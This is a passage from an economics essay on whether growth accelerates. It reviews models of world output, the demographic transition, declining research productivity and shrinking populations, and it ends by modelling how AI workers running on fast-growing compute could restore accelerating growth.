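*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses a different kind of equation to describe the same history of world output as a sequence of eras, each with its own constant growth rate. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubles every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era.

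In the simplest version, total output is the sum of these parts of the economy. The fastest-growing part is too small to notice at first. As its share of the total rises, the whole economy grows faster, even though no part has accelerated.

Hanson's preferred model differed from the recorded figures by an average of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. But a model with several eras has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better. Roodman also objects, in a reply to a later critique of smooth acceleration, that the model doesn't explain how one era leads to the next. Taken literally, it implies that a tiny industrial economy was already growing two million years ago.

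Hanson's model has also predicted recent growth poorly. In the model, the industrial part of the economy overtakes the older part in 2020, when total growth is between 5% and 6% a year and still rising. Actual growth has been nearer 3%. The slowdown since 1960 therefore counts against both Roodman's smooth curve and Hanson's version of separate eras.

Separate eras would not make explosive growth unlikely. Hanson calculates that if another era began and growth sped up by about as much as in earlier transitions, output would double every one to two weeks. He extrapolates from two or three past transitions, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he describes the data on the earliest eras as "pretty poor".

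### A slow step around the Industrial Revolution

The growth rate may instead have risen just once, over a few centuries around the Industrial Revolution, without continuing any earlier acceleration. Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that this fits the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to Kremer's population data up to 1700 and got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. These data are therefore compatible with both ordinary exponential growth (B = 0) and substantial acceleration. Roodman's value of 0.55 is just above the range.

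Economic historians have other explanations for the change. In Robert Allen's account, which Garfinkel summarises, expanding trade raised wages in England, where coal was unusually cheap. Employers could then profit from machines that used coal and saved labour, and the resulting growth supported more research. High wages and cheap coal set off the change, rather than the number of inventors. Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates the role of invention in earlier growth, much of which came from clearing land and spreading existing crops and livestock.

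In the discussion below the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that smooth acceleration is the simpler hypothesis and that the relatively good data since 1500 clearly show growth speeding up. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would look much the same. Only data from before 1500 could therefore settle the question, and those data are very poor.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model, although any B above zero produces accelerating growth. Garfinkel accepted this. The correction matters because the ancient figures can rule out strict proportionality and still leave a weaker feedback loop quite possible.

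England has unusually good records of wages and population. Using them, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate in *When Did Growth Begin?* that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600 and then began to rise, well before the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's line implies that a world of about 400 million people would have improved its technology by roughly 28% over those 350 years. The English estimate looks more like a late start than a gradual acceleration. But England was a small part of the world, and a country can go without growth for a long time while technology improves elsewhere.

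A single past step would weaken the case for a future explosion but not eliminate it. Garfinkel counts the agricultural and industrial revolutions as two jumps and on that basis puts the chance of at least one more above 50%, although the exact figure depends on starting assumptions.

### How much depends on the ancient figures?

Kremer and Roodman both take most of their population figures from 10,000 BC until modern times from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Garfinkel traces Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Some later figures are little more reliable. Guinnane reports that the atlas gives Afghanistan exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and gives 35% of countries the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. Other historians' similar world totals are weak confirmation, because these authors borrowed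 from one another and McEvedy and Jones wanted their totals to agree with earlier work.

Whether average population growth sped up after AD 1 depends on the estimate used for that year. McEvedy and Jones put the world's population at 170 million, partly because that number fit a smooth exponential curve. With their figures, average growth doubles from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. The demographer John Durand gave a range for AD 1 with a midpoint of 300 million. With that number instead, growth falls slightly, from 0.043% to 0.037%.

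Kremer answered the worry about smooth curves by arguing that if historians filled gaps by assuming constant growth, they would have hidden an acceleration, not created one. He was right, so the atlas was not biased in the model's favour. But figures that partly reflect an assumption of constant growth are weak evidence of whether growth was in fact constant.

Even much larger errors would not eliminate the very long-run increase in growth. If the estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BC were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, average growth from then until AD 1 would still be between 0.015% and 0.06% a year, compared with about 2% in the 1960s. Higher estimates for the Americas and Australia also leave the ranking of the isolated regions unchanged. But the ancient figures are not good enough to establish a precise value of B, a date for infinity or a steady acceleration before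 1500.

Population growth has more than halved since the 1960s, even though the world has more people and better technology than ever. Bad data cannot explain this slowdown, because the figures for those years are the best in the series, so at least one link in the loop must have changed.

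## Why did the loop break when families became richer?

The loop broke at the link from output to people. From about 1880, the leading economies kept getting richer while their birth rates fell. This fall was the second half of the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones.

### Deaths fell long before births

*Two universal pathways in demographic transition* describes how death rates usually fall first, and population grows quickly until birth rates follow. *Demographic, epidemiological, and health transitions* puts the gap between the two declines at 50 years or more. Before 1800, European women had five to eight children on average, and life expectancy was below 40. Between 1800 and 1950, women had 2.6 to 4.9 children, and life expectancy was 40 to 65. Where birth rates fell after death rates, natural increase added 0.5% to 1% to the population each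 year.

In the century after the 1740s, life expectancy at birth rose by 7 years in England and 15 in France, reaching 40 in both, according to *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997). Robert Fogel, an economic historian cited in the paper, attributes 85% of the fall in French death rates between 1785 and 1870 to better nutrition, so at that stage more output still meant more people. Birth rates peaked in 1871 in England and Wales and in 1875 in Germany. In England, annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 then fell 29%, from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

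Davidson's date of about 1880 for this turn is approximate and fits north-western Europe best. Birth rates in France and the United States had been falling since around 1800, while those in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America began to fall only after the Second World War.

The link between output and population had also been weakening for decades. In western Europe, population growth accounted for two thirds of the growth in total output between 1500 and 1820, according to Galor and Weil. Its share was 40% between 1820 and 1870, and 20% between 1929 and 1990. By 1880, most of the growth in output was already raising income per person rather than population.

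### The cost of parents' time

Gary Becker argued in 1960 that higher wages affect family size in two opposite ways. Parents can afford more children, but each hour they spend with a child costs them more in lost earnings. If the second effect is stronger, richer parents have fewer children.

Jones uses this idea to explain why births first rose and then fell. At very low wages, people have to work most of the time just to eat. A small rise in wages frees some of that time, and they have more children. Once food takes up little of their working time, the rising cost of an hour of child care matters more. Jones assumes that parents are fairly willing to have fewer children in exchange for other kinds of consumption, so births fall. Death rates fall with income throughout, and population growth, like births, rises at first and falls later.

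| Consumption per person (1990 dollars) | Population growth Jones tried to match | Growth in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | −0.05% |
| 948 | 0.82% (world, 1875–1900) | 1.05% |
| 2,792 | 2.02% (world, 1960–1970) | 1.79% |
| 4,533 | 1.81% (world, 1980–1990) | 1.81% |
| 20,000 | 0.7% | 0.77% |
| 50,000 | 0% | −0.04% |

The undated figures are Jones's rough guesses, and Jones chose the parents' preferences in the model to match all six growth rates. The close fit is therefore weak evidence that real parents had such preferences.

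Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, thinks the level of income had little to do with the fall in births. Births began to fall in the same decade, the 1870s, in western European countries with very different incomes. If parents had smaller families once they reached a certain income, births should have fallen much earlier in the richest countries. In France between 1876 and 1896, higher income was even associated with more births, after controlling for schooling, death rates and the literacy gap between men and women. But because that comparison holds schooling fixed, it would miss part of the effect of income if higher incomes led parents to have fewer children and send them to school.

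A version based on women's wages avoids some of these problems. Suppose a husband could earn 100 a week and a wife 50, and the wife does all the child care. If the wage she could earn doubles, the couple's potential income rises by a third, from 150 to 200, but the pay she gives up to care for children doubles. Children become harder to afford even though the family is richer. Galor cites a study of Sweden in which women's rising relative wages played an important part in the fall in births. In England, women's literacy rose from 76% of men's in 1840 to equal men's by 1900.

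### Fewer children with more schooling

In Galor and Weil's model, parents respond to how fast technology is changing, not to how rich they are. The idea comes from the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents if farming methods stay the same for generations. But when methods keep changing, the parents' experience goes out of date, and schooling helps children judge which new methods are worth using.

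Parents in the model care about their own consumption and their children's total future income. Once they can feed themselves comfortably, they spend a fixed fraction of their time raising children. Suppose a couple spends 30% of its time this way. They have six children if each child gets no schooling and takes 5% of their time, or three if schooling doubles the time each child takes. Doubling the couple's wages changes neither number, because it doubles both what they could earn and the income they give up to raise each child.

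When parents can barely feed themselves, higher wages free up time for raising children, so they have more. Faster technical change makes families richer, which at first allows more children, but it also makes schooling more valuable, which leads to fewer. The income effect is stronger early on, so population growth speeds up, but the schooling effect later outweighs it. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 years for those born around 1900.

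The best evidence for this account comes from the American South, where a campaign around 1910 got rid of hookworm, a parasite that mostly infected children and rarely killed them. Its disappearance made schooling more worthwhile without much effect on child deaths or parents' earnings. Galor reports that Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange found birth rates fell afterwards. This supports the idea that schooling lowers birth rates, but it cannot show that faster technical change made schooling more valuable in the 1870s.

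The schooling theory is hard to square with France, where births began to fall around 1800, long before schooling became widespread and while technical change was still slow. Galor helped to create the theory, so his dismissal of its rivals deserves some caution.

### Did parents need fewer births because more children survived?

Parents who expect some of their children to die may have extra children. When more children survive, parents need fewer births to reach the family size they want. But this alone would not slow population growth. Suppose parents want four surviving children. They have six if a third of children die, but only four if none do, so births fall by a third while the next generation stays the same size.

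Falling child mortality could have reduced the number of surviving children only if parents had been having more children than they wanted, on average, as insurance against an unusually bad run of deaths. Galor doubts that this was important enough to explain the fall. Deaths in England began to fall in the 1730s, about 140 years before the sharp fall in births. In a study of England between 1861 and 1951, Matthias Doepke found that falling child mortality by itself should have increased the number of surviving children per family, but the number fell. In France and the United States, births fell before child deaths did.

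Lower child mortality probably explains part of the fall in births, but much less of the fall in population growth. Galor also gives little weight to the theory that parents had fewer children because they stopped relying on them for support in old age. Before the transition, richer people had better access to other ways of saving, yet they had more surviving children than the poor.

### A loop that ends itself

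Whichever of these reasons mattered most, the loop may have ended itself. Kremer showed how this could happen by dropping the simple model's assumption that population adjusts immediately to better technology. In the fuller model, population growth rises with income up to a maximum, then falls as income rises further.

Income per person stays constant only if population grows fast enough to offset each improvement in technology. With α at two thirds, as before, population has to grow three times as fast as technology. If technology improves by 0.5% a year, population growth of 1.5% keeps income constant. As the population gets larger, technology improves faster, so population has to grow faster too, and at some point it cannot grow fast enough.

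Suppose technology now improves by 1% a year, but population can grow by at most 2%. Population would have to grow by 3% to keep income per person constant, so income per person rises by about 0.33% a year. Richer parents eventually have fewer children. Once population growth falls to 0.5%, the same progress in technology raises income per person by 0.83% a year, which reduces births further. The population explosion ends because families are getting richer, even without famine or a shortage of land.

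Galor and Weil reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, parents don't invest in schooling until technology improves faster than a certain rate. A growing population produces more ideas and eventually pushes progress past that rate. Better-educated children then speed up progress, which makes schooling even more valuable. If either model is right, accelerating growth caused the fall in births, though the early fall in France suggests that other causes also mattered.

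### Richer people instead of more people

After the transition, labour was no longer accumulable. Davidson describes the new sequence as more ideas, more output and richer people.

Better schooling made up for some of this, since educated people are more likely to invent things. English schooling roughly quadrupled over the nineteenth century, from 2.3 to 9.1 years. But schooling cannot grow without limit, since another fourfold increase would keep people in school for 36 years.

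In Galor and Weil's model, the link between growth and population changes direction. Davidson explains that faster growth then leads parents to have fewer children, which slows growth, while slower growth leads them to have more. This would keep growth steady. Davidson doubts this part of the model because the United Nations expects birth rates to keep falling this century.

### Did research simply get harder?

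Growth might also have stopped accelerating because new ideas had become much harder to find. To test this, suppose that population had continued to grow with output. With λ at 1, Kremer's condition for accelerating growth is then

land's share of output × β < 1

With β at 3.1, the estimate for the United States since 1930, growth accelerates if land's share is below 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

| Land's share of output | Land's share × β | Change in the population growth rate when population doubles |
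|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.03 | Falls by 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | Rises by 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | Rises by 61% |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | Rises by 80% |

The result does not depend on setting λ to 1. A lower λ would proportionally reduce the β estimated from the same data, so the break-even share would stay the same.

Growth would be almost steady at a land share of one third. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate even for poor farming societies. Landlords usually took less than half the crop from sharecroppers, and people also spent part of their time on work that used little land, such as making clothes and building houses. Land's share is much lower in industrial economies.

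The harder-research explanation passes this test only if we combine a farming society's land share with a modern estimate of β. With twentieth-century figures for both, growth would easily have accelerated if population had still depended on output. For the distant past, the right β is unknown, but growth accelerates with either Kremer's estimate of 0.6 or the 0.5 that Jones uses. The years around 1880 fall between these periods, so the test favours the fall in births as the explanation but doesn't settle the question.

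Growth could still have kept accelerating without a growing supply of labour if ideas had been easy enough to find. The table below uses the condition a + λ/β > 1, with λ at 1, capital's share at one third and land's share at 0.1. It measures research as spending that rises with output. Davidson reports the first two values of β, which come from fitting Roodman's model to data starting at different dates. The third is Roodman's recalculation from American research spending.

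| Data behind β | β | Sum if labour grows with output | Sum if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE | 0.8 | 2.15 | 1.58 |
| World output since AD 1000 | 2.3 | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| American research since 1930 | 4.0 | 1.15 | 0.58 |

Growth accelerates when the sum is above 1. This happens at all three values of β if labour grows with output, but only at the lowest value if it does not. A β of 2.3 or 4.0 is therefore compatible with the end of acceleration only because labour had stopped growing with output.

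If β really was as low as 0.8 for most of history, however, the fall in births alone would not have stopped acceleration, and research must have become harder as well. Davidson suspects that 0.8 is too low because the long-run data include one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research and business, that make ideas look easier to find than they were.

Davidson concludes that the fall in births was probably the crucial change, and that the increasing difficulty of research was at most a partial cause. But he says that the rival explanation could be true and that it is reasonable to be unsure why acceleration ended. The calculations support his view if β was already well above 1.5 by the late nineteenth century, but no one has measured it for that period.

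### A break in 1880 or in the 1960s?

The timing fits the theory less well. World population growth sped up after 1880, from 0.8% a year in the last quarter of the nineteenth century to 2.0% in the 1960s. If the whole world's population supplies new ideas, technological progress should have kept accelerating during those decades. Yet income growth per person in the leading economies rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century and then stopped rising.

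The loop broke partly because, after 1900, population grew fastest outside the countries that did most of the research. In poorer countries, medicines and farming methods from abroad reduced deaths while births stayed high. Most of the additional people had little schooling and no access to a laboratory, so they added much less to research than to population.

For the world as a whole, the break seems to have come in the 1960s. Growth in world income per person averaged 0.88% a year between 1850 and 1950. The average for each decade peaked at 3.1% in the 1960s, then fell to 2.1% in the 1970s and 1.3% in the 1980s, according to figures that Jones compiled. Population growth also peaked in the 1960s. World income had kept accelerating until then partly because poorer countries were adopting technology that the leading economies already had.

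In the main simulation of Jones's model, population growth peaks in 2025, about 60 years later than it actually did, and income growth peaks around 2125, about 160 years later than it actually did. The model does reproduce the order of events.

Jones also attributes much of the rise in invention to a cause outside the loop, which is that inventors receive a larger share of output and this draws more people into research. His simulated world produces about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as it did before 10,000 BCE. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, the help that old ideas give in finding new ones for a factor of about 4, and inventors' larger share of output for the remaining factor of 245. Jones did not measure that share for most of history. He chose the values that made the model match past population, so they also include the effects of any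 other causes that the model leaves out.

The leading economies are harder to explain. Davidson finds that their growth appears to accelerate in data going back to 1800, but hardly at all in data from 1900 onwards. They spent a rising share of output on research during the twentieth century, which should have sped up growth. But research also became harder, which probably offset much of the extra effort.

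The fall in births also came too late to explain why acceleration had stopped by 1900. A child not born in 1880 would have been only 20 by then. The workforce was still growing, and in Kremer's fuller model technology is likely to keep speeding up for a while after population growth begins to slow. The weakening link between output and population since 1820 may have made the acceleration end sooner. Or the nineteenth-century acceleration may have been the last part of a single step up in growth, as Garfinkel suggests, and would have ended anyway. The fall in births better explains why acceleration did not resume in the twentieth century than why it stopped.

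## What has kept growth steady since, and what if population shrinks?

Research effort kept growing after births fell, because the leading economies put a rising share of their people and money into it. Income per person still grew at only about 2% a year. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026) that US firms' real spending on research and development (R&D) has tripled since 1977, while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. The usual explanation is that research has become harder. If so, steady growth cannot continue once the number of researchers stops growing.

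### Why more researchers gave the same growth

Charles Jones proposed this theory, semi-endogenous growth, in 1995. In the research equation, technology grows steadily only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at n per year and technology at g, R^λ grows at λ·n and A^β at β·g. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate of technology:

g = λ·n/β

Technology growth moves towards λ·n/β whether it starts above or below that rate. If it is above, ideas get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, so growth slows. If it is below, the number of researchers grows faster than ideas get harder to find, so growth picks up.

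With λ at 1, β at 3.1 and the number of researchers growing at 4% a year, technology grows at 1.29% a year. Income per person grows faster than technology because a richer economy also builds more capital. When capital's share is one third, income per person grows 1.5 times as fast as technology, or 1.94% a year. This is close to the actual 2%, but partly because the estimate of β comes from American growth.

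| Growth in researchers | Long-run growth in technology | Long-run growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.29% | 1.94% |
| 1% a year | 0.32% | 0.48% |
| 0.4% a year | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| None | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

In the last case, growth slows but never stops. If the number of researchers stopped rising today, the growth rate of technology would halve in about 25 years and fall to a quarter of its present level in about 75.

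The formula leaves out θ, the constant in the research equation, so making research more efficient does not change the long-run growth rate. Neither does a one-time increase in the number of researchers. Doubling that number would temporarily speed up progress and leave technology about 25% higher than otherwise, but growth would then return to λ·n/β. In the model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, growth can instead swing between fast and slow periods if new ideas become hard enough to find, although the parameter values that produce these swings were chosen to stress-test the theory and are not estimates.

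### How much harder has research become?

The estimate of 3.1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. For the whole American economy, they measure technology growth as TFP growth, and the effective number of researchers as investment in intellectual property, such as R&D and software, divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If ideas were not getting harder to find, research productivity would stay constant. Its rate of decline, divided by the growth rate of technology, gives β when λ is 1.

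More people now go to college, so the average graduate may be less talented than before. Graduate wages would then understate how much the price of a given amount of talent has risen, making research effort seem to have grown more than it did. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with GDP per person in place of the wage, and β for the whole economy falls from 3.1 to 2.6. The table gives some of their other results using GDP per person.

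| What improved | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.4% | 2.6 |
| Computer chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.6% | 0.2 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.4% | 1.5 |
| Corn yields, counting only seed research | 1969–2009 | −8.7% | 6.3 |
| Corn yields, adding crop protection research | 1969–2009 | −5.0% | 3.7 |
| Cotton yields, adding crop protection research | 1969–2009 | +2.4% | −1.8 |
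| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −2.4% | Not estimated |

Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But density was doubling about every two years, so research productivity fell only slightly with each doubling, even though it fell quickly over time. That is why β for chips is only 0.2. Corn yields, by contrast, rose slowly while seed research grew rapidly, so each percentage gain ended up taking much more research.

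In medicine, research effort rose ninefold after 1970, but drug approvals showed little trend. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, so by 2014 the overall fall was a factor of 5. This measure is rough because it counts minor and major drugs equally.

Bloom and colleagues write that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere they look. The wider measure for cotton is an exception, and the crop results depend heavily on which research is included. But the general pattern does not depend on one country or research group. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found the same decline in research productivity among firms in China and Germany. An essay published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed the debate and found considerable agreement that constant research effort has not produced constant percentage progress.

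### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to turn into growth?

That agreement covers what happened but not its cause. Bloom and colleagues infer β from growth in output, so anything that weakens the link between ideas and output will look like research getting harder. Fort and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by matching patents to almost every American firm with employees.

Between 1977 and 2017, firms produced more and more patents per dollar of R&D, including breakthrough patents and patents that other firms cited, so the increase was not simply in trivial ones. A 1% increase in a firm's R&D went with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. The link between patents and growth did not weaken. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster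 between 2012 and 2017.

The part of firms' growth that their own patents could not explain declined after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies keep competitors out. They also point out that fitting a separate β to each industry and period can match any data. The range in the table, from −1.8 to 6.3, makes that a reasonable criticism.

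This is strong evidence against the simple story that inventors are running out of ideas. If every patent added the same amount to technology, rising patents per dollar would require β to be below 1. But many valuable ideas are never patented, and Fort and colleagues note that in their results, more R&D predicts more patents, not faster percentage growth in patents. It is also hard to tell whether a patent in 2015 represented as much progress as one in 1977.

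Whatever the cause, growth has stayed steady only while research effort has risen. But if the cause is regulation or weak competition, better policy could raise growth for a time without more researchers.

### The share of people doing research cannot rise for ever

The number of researchers in OECD countries grew about 3.6% a year from 1981, reaching 3.4 times its initial level by the mid-2010s. Population grew much more slowly. The difference came from longer schooling and a growing share of workers in research, both of which have limits.

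Suppose one worker in a hundred does research, the workforce grows at 1% a year and the number of researchers grows at 4%. One worker in ten would be a researcher after 77 years, and every worker after about 154. The practical limit comes sooner because the people best suited to research tend to enter it first. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu, who use this selection to explain falling research productivity. On that account, part of the measured decline comes from the change in who does research, and that part should end when the share of workers doing research stops rising.

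Jones estimates that such temporary sources account for 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s, according to For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. Population growth, the one source in the theory that could have continued indefinitely, accounts for only the remaining 0.3 points.

The temporary sources of growth may last for a long time yet. China and India have only recently begun to educate large numbers of potential researchers, and women have long faced barriers to becoming inventors. Since ideas cross borders, a new laboratory in Bangalore can help sustain growth in Boston. But once talented people everywhere can enter research, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

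### If the population shrinks

The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026). Growing from about 8.3 billion today to that peak means average growth of less than 0.4% a year. Where few children die, women need to have about 2.1 children each to keep a population steady. Fertility is below that level in 131 of 237 countries and areas, home to about 68% of the world's people, according to UN figures reported in Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries* (2026).

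The peak may come much sooner. Red Star News's *新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a new paper by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author that projects a peak of 9 billion people in 2056. They estimate world fertility in 2026 at about 2.2 or lower. That may already be below the replacement level, which is slightly above 2.1 for the whole world because of child mortality. They also find no country where the long-run fall in fertility has clearly stopped.

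Most growth models assume that population is constant or growing. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens if it shrinks at a constant rate η. In his simplified model there is no capital, everyone both works and comes up with ideas, and income per person rises in step with technology. If g₀ is growth today, income per person eventually stops at this multiple of its present level:

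(1 + β·g₀/(λ·η))^(1/β)

If growth starts at 1% a year, population falls by 1% a year, λ is 1 and β is 3, living standards rise by another 59% (a multiple of the cube root of 4, or 1.59) and then stay there while the population dwindles. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, which fit the evidence about as well, the total gain is 91%.

In total, a population that shrinks by 1% a year for ever supplies only as many years of work as today's population would supply in a century. With λ at 1, it therefore ends up with the same technology that a constant population would reach after 100 years. The next table shows this, with income today set to 1. A β of zero is Romer's 1990 model, in which ideas never get harder to find.

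| Case | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, constant population | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 | None |
| β = 0, population falls 1% a year | 1.48 | 1.88 | 2.37 | 2.72 |
| β = 3, constant population | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.91 | None |
| β = 3, population falls 1% a year | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.59 |

A shrinking population eventually stops growth even if ideas never get harder to find, so this result doesn't depend on Bloom and colleagues being right about β. A high β does make the final standard of living much lower, and for the first 50 years it slows growth more than the shrinking population does.

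If generations are 30 years apart, a population decline of 1% a year corresponds to about 1.6 children per woman. That is not extreme, since rich countries as a group were already at 1.7 in the UN figures from 2019 that Jones used.

Fewer people would share the existing machines and buildings, but this capital wears out at 3% to 5% a year or more, so a population falling by 1% a year would not keep gaining capital per person to make up for the lack of new ideas. If people kept moving to cities, where they may be more inventive, that would only delay the slowdown.

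A more serious objection is that the decline may not last. Some groups have many children, such as Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have averaged more than seven per woman in recent decades. If their descendants keep having large families, their share of the population will rise, and they could eventually make the whole population grow again. Jones accepts that this matters and does not claim that population must shrink for ever. In a version of the model where parents choose how many children to have, society can escape stagnation through policies that encourage enough births. If it waits too long, though, even the best policy may not restore growth.

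### Could growth stay steady without more people?

In Romer's model, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever, because β is exactly zero. It also implies that tripling research would triple the growth rate, which is not what happened in the United States.

The theory is also criticized for requiring β to be exactly zero without explaining why it should be. If β is even slightly above zero, a constant number of researchers produces growth that fades. If β is slightly below zero, growth accelerates and technology becomes infinite at a finite date. Davidson found that many other theories of steady growth share this weakness, and cites a proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of them needs some parameter to take an exact value.

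The criticism is stronger for growth over an unlimited future than for the past 150 years. Suppose growth starts at 2% and the number of researchers is constant. After 150 years, growth would still be 1.5% if β were 0.1, and 2.9% if β were −0.1. Growth could therefore look steady for quite a long time if β were close to zero, though we would still need to explain why it was so close.

Semi-endogenous growth also depends on an exact assumption, that the number of researchers grows at a constant rate. But we can check this assumption, and we already know that the population growth that supplies those researchers is slowing.

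Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020) describes how growth could stay steady without such a coincidence. More investment in research would normally make growth accelerate. In Peretto's model, better returns also attract new firms, which spreads the investment across more of them. If total research and the number of firms both quadruple, each firm does as much research as before and its products improve at the same pace. Firms keep entering until there is nothing more to gain, and they enter at exactly the rate that keeps growth constant.

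Davidson gives two reasons to doubt this. First, the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, but many markets have become more concentrated. Second, if a government banned new firms, the model's output would become infinite in finite time, which implies that opening a private business does enormous harm. These objections count more against Peretto's model than against the general idea that some market pressure could keep growth steady, so Davidson became slightly more confident in steady growth after studying the model.

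### Slower growth without AI

Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady economic growth of recent times. If it does, economic growth should slow over this century, and the period of steady growth may have been temporary.

By a rough calculation, technology growth would fall from about 1.3% a year to 0.65% in 30 years if the number of researchers grew only as fast as the UN's projected population from now on. By the mid-2080s, income per person in the leading economies would be growing at roughly 0.7% a year. This estimate is probably too pessimistic about the next few decades, because the share of people doing research is still likely to rise, especially in Asia.

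Economists have not generally forecast such a slowdown. Davidson reports a survey in which their average forecast for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year. Part of that growth could come from poorer countries adopting existing technology, so the forecast is compatible with slower growth at the frontier. Few of the respondents specialised in such long-range forecasts, and a century of steady growth makes 2% a natural guess. Without AI, slowing growth is at least as likely as another century at 2%, because the known ways of sustaining that rate require either a supply of researchers that keeps growing or a balancing mechanism that nobody has convincingly identified.

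## How could AI restore the loop?

AI systems need chips, electricity and buildings, and an economy that produces more can buy more of all three. If AI systems can do people's work, labour again becomes an input that can be accumulated through investment. Davidson describes a new loop in which more ideas lead to more output, which leads to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas.

| Period | What higher output led to | Does labour grow with output? | Growth |
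|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people | Yes | Sped up |
| Since about 1880 | Richer people with smaller families | No | Settled near 2% per person in the leading economies |
| With AI that can do most work | More AI systems | Yes | Speeds up again, if the theory is right |

How much growth would change depends on whether AI takes over the production of goods and services, research, or both.

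### A workforce that doubles in months

It takes about 20 years to raise and educate a worker. Even in 1968, when the world's population was growing fastest, it would have taken 33 years to double at that rate. The number of researchers in OECD countries has grown faster, but still takes about 20 years to double.

The stock of AI chips grows much faster. Its total computing capacity has grown an estimated 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, for the research organisation Epoch AI). The capacity sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has since grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year (Juniewicz and You, 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). But newer chips run AI agents more efficiently, so Li (2026) estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew nearly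 twice as much that year as raw computing capacity did.

The number of virtual workers that chips could run depends on how much computing a person's work requires. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. The brain might perform ten times as many operations, which would reduce the number to 1 million. But the capacity of the Nvidia chips in use has been doubling every ten months. At that rate, a tenfold error would delay reaching 10 million by less than three years.

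*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such growth could speed up research quite suddenly. Suppose AI does 1% of the world's research and triples its work each year, while human research grows by 4% a year. Total research effort grows by 6% in the first year, 42% in the fourth and 85% in the fifth. AI's growth rate stays the same throughout, but it has little effect on the total until AI does a large share of the work.

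Chip capacity cannot keep growing this fast forever, because part of the growth comes from spending a rising share of output on chips. That share can still rise a lot. Trammell and Korinek put American spending on all information-processing equipment at less than 2% of GDP. Once the share stops rising, growth in the number of AI workers can come only from growth in output and improvements in chips and software.

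*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective computing capacity, which includes gains from better software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the number of artificial researchers would grow 18-fold in about 15 months, whereas research effort on computer chips took four decades to grow that much. With constant spending, it would take somewhat longer, because some of the tenfold growth comes from higher spending on hardware.

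### If AI automates only production

Suppose AI and robots can do every job in producing goods and services, but people still do all the research. By the replication argument, twice as many machines then produce twice as much, and output is proportional to capital:

Y = B·K

B is the yearly output per unit of capital. If the economy saves a fraction s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

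s·B − δ

If a machine produces output worth its own cost in a year, B is 1. With savings of 40% and depreciation of 10%, growth is 0.4 × 1 − 0.1, or 30% a year. Savings of 40% are high, but some East Asian countries have reached that level.

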